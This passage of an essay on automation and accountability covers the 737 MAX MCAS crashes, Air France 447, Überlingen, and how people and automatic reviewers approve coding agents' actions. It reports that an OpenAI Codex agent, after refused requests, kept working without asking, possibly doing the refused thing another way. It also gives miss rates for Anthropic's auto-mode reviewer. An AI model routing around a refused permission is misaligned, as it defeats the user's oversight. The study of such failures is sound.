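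Pilots knew even less. About three hours after the meeting on March 30, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. But minutes from 2013 record a worry about cost, because presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

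### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali with a left angle-of-attack vane that read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair firm had miscalibrated it. The flight-control software, MCAS, activated 12 times in the three minutes and 40 seconds the crew needed to work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain's report didn't mention the stall warning or that the crew had used the cutout switches to stop the motor.

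Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air 610. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, as Boeing had expected, but took ten seconds to use the trim switch. For a while the captain kept control by trimming against each movement. The first officer then took over and trimmed too little, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT criticised the airline's maintenance and reporting as well as MCAS.

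An alert that the two vanes disagreed might have helped both crews and mechanics. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought, Lion Air not among them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for 2020.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off on March 10, 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left vane failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right vane read 15.3. The crew trimmed against MCAS and then cut power to the motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

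Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by a false sensor reading, as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out. It believes something, most likely a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane. It also calls the bureau's complaint about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. These objections affect how much blame Boeing deserves for the second crash. But a bird strike is an ordinary hazard for a sensor on an aircraft's nose, and it should not be able to put the aircraft into a dive.

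### Who answered for it

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty, about $2.5 billion in total. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then offered to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the government agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. Families of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

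Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, whom they accused of hiding MCAS's expansion from the FAA. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The House Committee had been unable to establish whether he knew of the redesign when he asked to shorten the manual. Forkner worked on manuals and training and had not chosen the single vane or the 2.5-degree limit, so even a conviction would not have held any individual criminally responsible for those choices.

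Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle regulators' claims that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety.

The FAA was held to account mainly through criticism and new legislation. After the first crash, its staff reviewed how Boeing had presented MCAS. They found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules, though their review remained an unfinished draft. The House Committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft type within five months as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate. Congress tightened them in December 2020. Boeing's corrected MCAS compares readings from both vanes, acts only once per event and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls on the column.

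### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In 2000, David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied how airline crews work with automation, described a type of system that is "strong, silent, difficult to direct". A system is strong if it has the authority to do important things without being asked. It is silent if people cannot easily see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is difficult to direct if they cannot easily stop or redirect it.

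MCAS had all three properties, and together they hid how far its authority exceeded its ability. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, but this apparently good record was not evidence that MCAS would be reliable with a broken vane, because uneventful flights with a working vane did not test that.

When the vane did fail, the symptoms pointed elsewhere. The same false reading set off a stall warning and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, but a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. The Lion Air crews had only minutes to diagnose a fault in a system they had never heard of. (How well people take over from failing automation is a subject in itself.)

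The software lowered the nose in response to a high angle-of-attack reading, as its specification required, so in a narrow sense it worked. Judging the code separately from the vane, the alerts and the pilots' training makes automation look more reliable than it is in use.

AI agents often write at length about what they are doing, but they can still be silent about what a supervisor needs to know. The clerk who supervises refunds sees a one-line reason for each payment, and "item arrived broken, return confirmed" looks the same whether the agent has checked the return or only relied on what the customer said. That text is useful only if it helps the clerk tell these cases apart.

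### Good at one task and poor at the next

MCAS had one job, and engineers could have listed the ways it might fail. An AI agent may be given many tasks, and its ability can vary greatly between ones that look similar to an outsider. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working unaided on research tasks, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. A company that judged its agents by their monitoring would trust them too much with the serving code.

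An agent that runs under an engineer's login may have permission both to write serving code and to read logs. Granting these permissions together works reasonably well for people, since someone who writes good serving code can usually read a log, but inferring one skill from another is much riskier with an agent.

Small differences in reliability also become large over a long task. If each action succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* actions all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.5% per action, 200 actions all succeed about 37% of the time.

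The same calculation can give the reliability per action from a task's success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that both of OpenAI's task types take 200 actions and that any error makes the task fail. A 79% success rate then requires about 99.88% reliability per action, and a 25% success rate requires about 99.31%. Someone who watched a few dozen actions from each task type would probably not notice this difference of less than 0.6 percentage points.

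Independence means that the chance of an error is the same at every action, whatever happened earlier. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will get many of its steps wrong. Suppose the agent is 99.9% reliable per action on nine tasks out of ten, and 95.9% reliable on the tenth. The average is still 99.5%, but about 74% of tasks now finish without an error, twice as many as before, although the tenth task almost always fails. An average is therefore a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do, unless someone can tell in advance which tasks it is likely to fail.

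The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects an error. If the agent or a checker corrects a share *c* of errors before they do any harm, and *e* is the error rate per action, the chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With *e* at 0.5% and 200 actions:

| Share of errors corrected in time | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

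Recovery can therefore matter more than accuracy. Recovery works well for code, where a failed test reveals the mistake and the agent can try again, but badly for actions the agent cannot reverse, such as the deletion at PocketOS. When Boeing assessed MCAS, it in effect set *c* at 100%, because it assumed pilots would correct every unwanted movement fully and in time.

### Permission by task and by harm

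A sensible permission would then depend on the type of task and on how bad an error could be. Aviation's severity classes are a useful model, although MCAS is a reminder that a wrong class undermines everything that follows from it. The refund shop could set a tolerable error rate for each task and ask how much evidence would support it. There is a convenient rule for this. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without an error, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. The rates here are invented:

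| Task | Worst result of one error | Tolerable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for the clerk | The clerk deletes it | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Refund up to $15 | $15 lost | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Refund up to $500 | $500 lost | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Permanently delete customer accounts | Records lost for good | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At 1,200 refunds a day, the agent would get through 3,000 in two and a half days. A person would need 250 hours to check them against the warehouse records at five minutes each, which is expensive but possible. Running three million trial deletions isn't feasible, so an agent can't realistically earn permission to delete accounts through a good record. The shop would have to keep a copy of the accounts, require a second check or withhold the permission. The trials must also use the same model, tools and data as the real work,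 and the shop should repeat them when any of these changes or when it raises a limit.

A serious objection to being this strict is that nobody can learn what an agent is able to do without letting it do something. Boeing discovered the MAX's low-speed handling problem by flying it, and a shop that allows no automatic refunds will never find out how good its agent is at them. Limits also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46%, so limits that were right in spring may have been needlessly tight by autumn. Holding back a capable agent has other drawbacks too, including slower refunds for honest customers.

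The objection is right that an agent needs some authority before it can be proven reliable, but this justifies small, reversible grants much better than large ones. The agent could propose refunds for a month while the clerk decides, and then pay the $15 ones itself. Raising the limit after that is harder, because evidence gathered at one level may not hold at a higher one. Boeing's simulator tests at 0.6 degrees were poor evidence about 2.5 degrees. Likewise, a good record on $15 phone cases would be weak evidence about $480 coffee machines, which are far more attractive to people making false claims.

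## When people answer for a system they can watch but not steer

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS's errors. Operators of many other automated systems similarly watch a machine that usually works, have to take over when it doesn't, and answer for the result. Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to do this job badly, and they understand the reasons fairly well.

### Ironies of automation

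*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in a chemical plant may be start-ups and breakdowns. The machine takes over the routine work, which used to give the operators practice for these difficult cases.

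An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner when an alarm forces them to take over. They may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Breakdowns also require more skill than normal operation.

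Operators lose information as well as practice. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over when the automation fails has no such warm-up and must act knowing very little about the plant's current state.

Vigilance experiments show that even highly motivated people can watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour before their attention slips. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, though somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

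Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it, which she calls "an impossible task". The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the original job, it is also a poor test of the machine.

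Suggested remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift and practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's experiments and does not show that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 2% of them. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10%, the number mishandled still falls from two to one. The plant is safer even though the operators' failure rate has risen, and an operator who answers for the one failure gets no credit for the 90 emergencies that automation prevented.

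### Two studies of the double bind

Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear regulator encouraged power companies to write detailed work procedures. The managers of one nuclear plant went further and required staff to follow every procedure word for word. Larry Hirschhorn examined the results in a 1993 study, which Woods and colleagues summarise.

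The procedures had gaps, sometimes contradicted each other and could not cover every situation. A worker who followed a bad procedure might do the job badly. Waiting for permission to depart from it delayed the work, and a worker who departed from it without permission had to answer for anything that went wrong. The operators held licences and could be fined personally. There was an official way to change a procedure, but it was slow, which is unsurprising because an easy route would have weakened the policy.

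The staff responded with a covert way of working that one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This probably kept the plant running, but it would also have hidden the faults in the procedures from the managers who could correct them. We can't tell from one plant how common this is, or whether the covert system was more dangerous than strict compliance would have been.

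Managers had some reason to be strict. Woods and colleagues describe other research on nuclear operators who used paper instructions in real and simulated accidents. Some kept following a procedure that no longer fitted the situation. Others saw that it didn't fit but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect. If managers punish both errors, operators risk punishment whether they follow the procedure or adapt it. Explaining the purpose of each step may help more than punishment. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when the instructions explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

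Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied how an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules, put technicians in a double bind when they used it to diagnose faults. The technicians supplied data in response to the program's questions, and the program produced a diagnosis. Its designers had assumed that it could solve any problem given the right data. A technician with a different theory had to pursue it separately, because the program provided no way to enter it.

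This division of labour worked badly when there were complications, such as an unusual fault, a mistake in carrying out an instruction or a bug in the program. Recovering from these requires someone who understands where the diagnosis is heading, and the technicians' role gave them little chance to understand this.

Woods and colleagues describe the evidence on separating responsibility from authority as limited but consistent. Woods also co-wrote the 1987 study, so this isn't an independent assessment. Modern agents are more flexible than the expert system in that study, because a user can interrupt and suggest another explanation in plain language. But a user who sees only one proposed command at a time, and can only allow or refuse it, is not much better placed than the technicians were.

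### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It measured its airspeed with three *Pitot probes*, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed a sequence that Particle.news' *Paris Court of Appeal Convicts Air France and Airbus* (2026) summarises. In outline:

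1. Ice crystals at high altitude blocked the probes, and the airspeed readings became inconsistent.
2. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand.
3. The crew raised the nose, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed.
4. The angle of attack became too large and the wings stalled, which means that air no longer flowed smoothly over them and they lost much of their lift.
5. The crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft fell into the sea.

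A pilot normally recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack and lets the aircraft regain speed. On flight 447, the angle reached 41.5 degrees and the speed fell below 60 knots. Experts whom the Paris Court of Appeal relied on said the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

Once the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had full authority over the aircraft and responsibility for everyone on board, but they lacked the ability to use that authority properly. The Cour d'appel de Paris found in *Les fautes retenues* (2026) that Air France had not properly trained its pilots for this failure and had underestimated the repeated icing incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009.

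The court found four faults by Airbus. In the first seconds of the failure, the cockpit display gave no general message explaining its cause. Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident, and it was slow to tell airlines what it knew. It had also kept the failure classed as "major". The court thought it should have been "hazardous", which would have allowed regulators to require corrective action and ground the aircraft. Boeing had similarly classed MCAS as "major".

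Other crews at the airline had met the same icing and landed safely, so the failure was survivable, and the defence argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. But those earlier incidents also gave both companies time to prepare the next crew. Raising the nose was a serious mistake, but the court said that better training and information would have made it less likely.

### From acquittal to conviction

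The case took 17 years to reach a conviction. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, but an appeals chamber sent it to trial in May 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed ten days later.

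On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) lists a fine of €225,000 for each company, the maximum available. Together, the fines come to about €2,000 for each person who died.

Both courts thought the companies had been careless, so they disagreed mainly about causation. The appeal court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). These findings are hard to reconcile, because an indirect contribution leaves room for other causes, including the pilots' actions. They are easier to reconcile if "responsible" means legally to blame, since a pilot's action can be part of the cause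 even when the pilot should not answer for it.

The conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, arguing that the judgment contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier dismissal and acquittal. Air France is also appealing, and Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the airline's objection that courts had already ruled out its criminal liability twice. The Court of Cassation reviews only questions of law, but it can annul the judgment and order a new hearing. It had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

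### Confirmed handover and safe stop

The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected without any check that the crew was ready. Engineers working on highly automated cars have tried to avoid this kind of sudden handover. The HAVEit project, which gave drivers a right of override even in an emergency, had a stricter procedure for ordinary transfers of control:

1. The car asks the driver to take over while it is still able to drive.
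2. It continues to drive until it detects that the driver has responded, for instance by taking hold of the wheel.
3. It then releases control and shows the driver that it has done so.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down and brings itself to a safe stop.

The machine and the human must each confirm the handover, so there should be no moment when neither is driving. The safe stop covers a driver who is asleep, ill or not paying attention.

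The method only works if the machine can keep operating for a while. A car that has lost its sensors may not be able to continue for those seconds, and an autopilot without a reliable airspeed reading has a similar problem. A driver with a hand on the wheel may still not understand the traffic. Bainbridge's operators needed at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a plant, and a car can't wait that long in a motorway lane.

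Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but not every system can stop. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be stabilised instead. Some failures develop within seconds, too quickly for a person to work out what is happening, so they require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built.

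By this standard, most office work is easy to make safe. If an agent stops while preparing sales figures, the accountants get them late. If it stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, both copies may be unusable. The deployer of an agent doing that kind of work should decide beforehand where it can pause and how it can undo an unfinished step. The deployer should also make sure that an unanswered request for permission counts as a refusal.

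### What people do with approval prompts

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or contact an outside system. Each approval prompt is a small handover, because the agent has chosen the action but the user takes responsibility for allowing it. A click shows only that somebody pressed a button, so it is weaker evidence that the user is ready to take that responsibility than a driver's grip on the wheel is of readiness to drive.

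*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports how software practitioners deal with these prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, because the answers were self-reported.

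Time pressure was a common reason for not checking everything. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another had three hours to deliver some work and planned to test the result without reading any of it. An employee who skips the reading to keep up may later have to explain an accident.

People were more careful when they thought a mistake would have serious consequences. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% would never grant an agent full administrator rights. The study's volunteers came partly from online forums and the researchers' own contacts, so these percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

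Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from doing what the user refused. After one interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The user couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues propose that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single command.

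Anthropic has published larger figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

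The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because their own projects weren't at stake, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. The fall from 17% to 5% fits Bainbridge's account of fading attention, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How habits change with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step in advance.

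This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if mistakes are visible and reversible. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Part of the change may reflect users' preferences rather than growing trust. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users who wanted the agent to work more independently first had to learn how to change the settings, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

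By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts disabled. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Prompts give no protection once annoyed users disable them, so a company comparing approvals with their alternatives should include the possibility that users will turn approvals off.

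### Automatic approvers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions. In August 2026 it became the default in new Claude Code sessions on most plans. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders what was flagged.

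In early tests, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

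In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

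Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the experiment and deliberately used "clearly dangerous" commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. An automatic approver is therefore probably much better than a tired person at recognising obvious danger, but less dependable when the danger depends on what the user meant.

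Auto mode also leaves the user further from the work. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user, who may not have looked at the task for hours. Bainbridge warned about this kind of handover, in which the difficult cases go to the person with the least recent practice. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the process instead, which is closer to the car's safe stop. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

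### A day of 200 prompts

Suppose an employee of the refund shop gets 200 prompts a day from a coding agent, and one requested action in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 0.2 harmful requests a day, or one every five days. If the employee catches half of them, 0.1 a day get through, which is one every ten days. The table keeps the same invented workload and changes only the share caught:

| Reviewer | Share caught | One harmful action passes about every |
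|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 5 days |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 5.3 days |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 5.8 days |
| Employee in the example | 50% | 10 days |
| Auto mode, on obvious dangers | 89% | 45 days |

Review by an average tester would thus delay the next accident by less than a day. Even the employee who catches half would have an accident about every two weeks of work, and a company with 50 such employees would have five a day. Calling each accident a personal failure would be odd when the company could predict the total from the start.

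Approval also takes time. At ten seconds a prompt, the employee spends about 33 minutes a day on approvals and catches one harmful action every ten days, so each catch takes about five and a half hours. That is worthwhile if it saves a customer database, but too long if it saves a scratch file.

### The case for asking

A poor reviewer who catches half the errors is still useful if the alternative is catching none. Prompts also show people what an agent is doing. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they understood an agent better when they could follow its steps, and found it hard to reconstruct what had happened from the final result. Someone who has watched the work is better prepared to take over, although keeping up with it by answering many routine requests is tiring.

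People also seem to use more judgement on questions that warrant it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent will try to achieve, and users often know more about that than about a line of code. They may reject a plan just because they want different work, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of caution, but they suggest that most users don't approve everything by reflex.

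Approvals are most useful for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose ten of the employee's 200 daily requests are for irreversible actions, which account for half of all the harm. If the employee reviews all 200 and catches half of the harmful ones, an irreversible mistake gets through every 20 days. If only those ten require approval and the employee catches 80% of the harmful ones, an irreversible mistake gets through every 50 days. Ten reviews of two minutes each take 20 minutes a day, down from 33. The other harmful actions now go through without review, so the shop needs backups to repair the damage.

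The 80% is a guess, and choosing the right ten actions may be harder than it sounds. Salerno and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When people could set rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them and then approved the harmful actions when prompted. So the company should probably decide which actions need approval, and each prompt should show what the user would lose and whether a backup exists.

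The refund shop could do the same for its clerk. It could hold back the 40 largest refunds that have no warehouse scan, instead of showing the clerk 1,200 refunds as they go out. The clerk would have 12 minutes for each, enough to phone the warehouse, and each held refund would go out only if the clerk approved it.

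## Who decides when human and machine, or two machines, disagree

If a large refund goes out only when the clerk approves it, the clerk's decision outranks the agent's. Disagreements are harder to resolve when two parties can give orders about the same action and nobody has clearly settled whose order counts. That uncertainty contributed to a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002, and aviation now has an unusually clear rule for such conflicts.

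### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system (official documents call such systems ACAS). When a collision looks likely, TCAS issues a spoken and visual command to climb or descend, called a *resolution advisory*, or RA. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

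BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the climb command, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
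| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller therefore had to cover two workstations and two radio frequencies while a delayed Airbus approached a nearby airport. Maintenance had cut off the main telephone lines and the visual collision alarm, but the controller did not know the alarm was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone. The order to descend came at least a minute too late to guarantee the required separation.

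Even so, the late order would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. By the time of the crash, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude. Only one combination of choices was disastrous:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing keeps to its clearance and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
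| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They separate |

TCAS can reverse a command when a crew does the opposite, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed too close in altitude for a reversal.

### What the rules said in 2002

The Tupolev's crew had inconsistent rules. The pilots' procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. One of ICAO's technical annexes warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS.

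In 1997, ICAO had circulated clearer guidance advising pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow the advisory, but it was in an attachment on training. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS. BFU lists the descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause. It assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, so the order in which the two commands arrived may have mattered more than which one officially took priority.

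A warning came before the Überlingen collision, in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring people on board, after a controller's instruction conflicted with a collision-avoidance advisory. ICAO sent governments an urgent letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), eight weeks after Überlingen.

### How responsibility moves with authority

ICAO then rewrote the pilots' procedure, and governments widely supported the change, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). The British version, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. While the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow the advisory, "the controller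 ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between it and other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects.

A transfer takes place in this order:

1. TCAS issues an advisory, and the pilots follow it at once.
2. They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.
3. The controller may no longer try to change the aircraft's flight path.
4. When the conflict is over, the pilots return to their clearance and report it.
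5. The controller acknowledges the report and becomes responsible again.

The controller temporarily loses both the authority to direct the aircraft and the responsibility for separating it from other aircraft. If the controller kept that responsibility, they would answer for a manoeuvre that the rules forbid them to change.

TCAS takes priority because it commands a manoeuvre only when ordinary separation has already failed or is about to. The controller may not know about the advisory and cannot coordinate with it. A crew that ignores its advisory also puts the other aircraft at greater risk. According to the training guidance attached to ICAO's letter, the crew's aircraft then restricts the choices of the other aircraft's TCAS so much that the other aircraft would be better protected if the first had carried no TCAS at all.

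ICAO also ranks warning systems against each other. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground outrank TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft is no use if it leads to a crash into the ground. When a ground or wind warning sounds, TCAS stops giving commands and mutes its voice alerts, so pilots don't have to remember that part of the ranking.

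Responsibility passes from the controller to the pilots when the aircraft leaves its clearance, which may be before the controller knows it has. The part of the rule that releases the controller already existed in 2002. On its wording, the Zurich controller stopped being responsible for separating the Boeing from the Tupolev when the Boeing began its TCAS descent, but he went on directing the Tupolev into its path. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report the descent, partly because the frequency was busy. BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically, and ICAO was already studying whether this was feasible. Releasing someone from responsibility is fair to them, but they may still interfere if they don't know they have been released.

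### The commander's authority

US federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it, and in this respect the pilot ranks above both the controller and TCAS. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. Europe's rules of the air give pilots similar powers.

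These provisions fit the inequality from the first section well. The commander has very wide responsibility, so the law gives them equally wide authority. The emergency clause lets the commander break a rule when obeying it would prevent them from keeping the aircraft safe. The written report then makes them accountable for how they used that exception.

The commander has final authority over the flight, and the TCAS rule preserves it by letting pilots disregard an advisory if following it "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". The BFU agrees in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but points out that in a collision conflict they have no better basis for it than TCAS provides. The Überlingen crews were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, and could see each other's lights but couldn't reliably judge altitude from them. In the 36 seconds before the collision, the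 commanders were less able than TCAS to choose whether to climb or descend.

### Should a person always have the last word?

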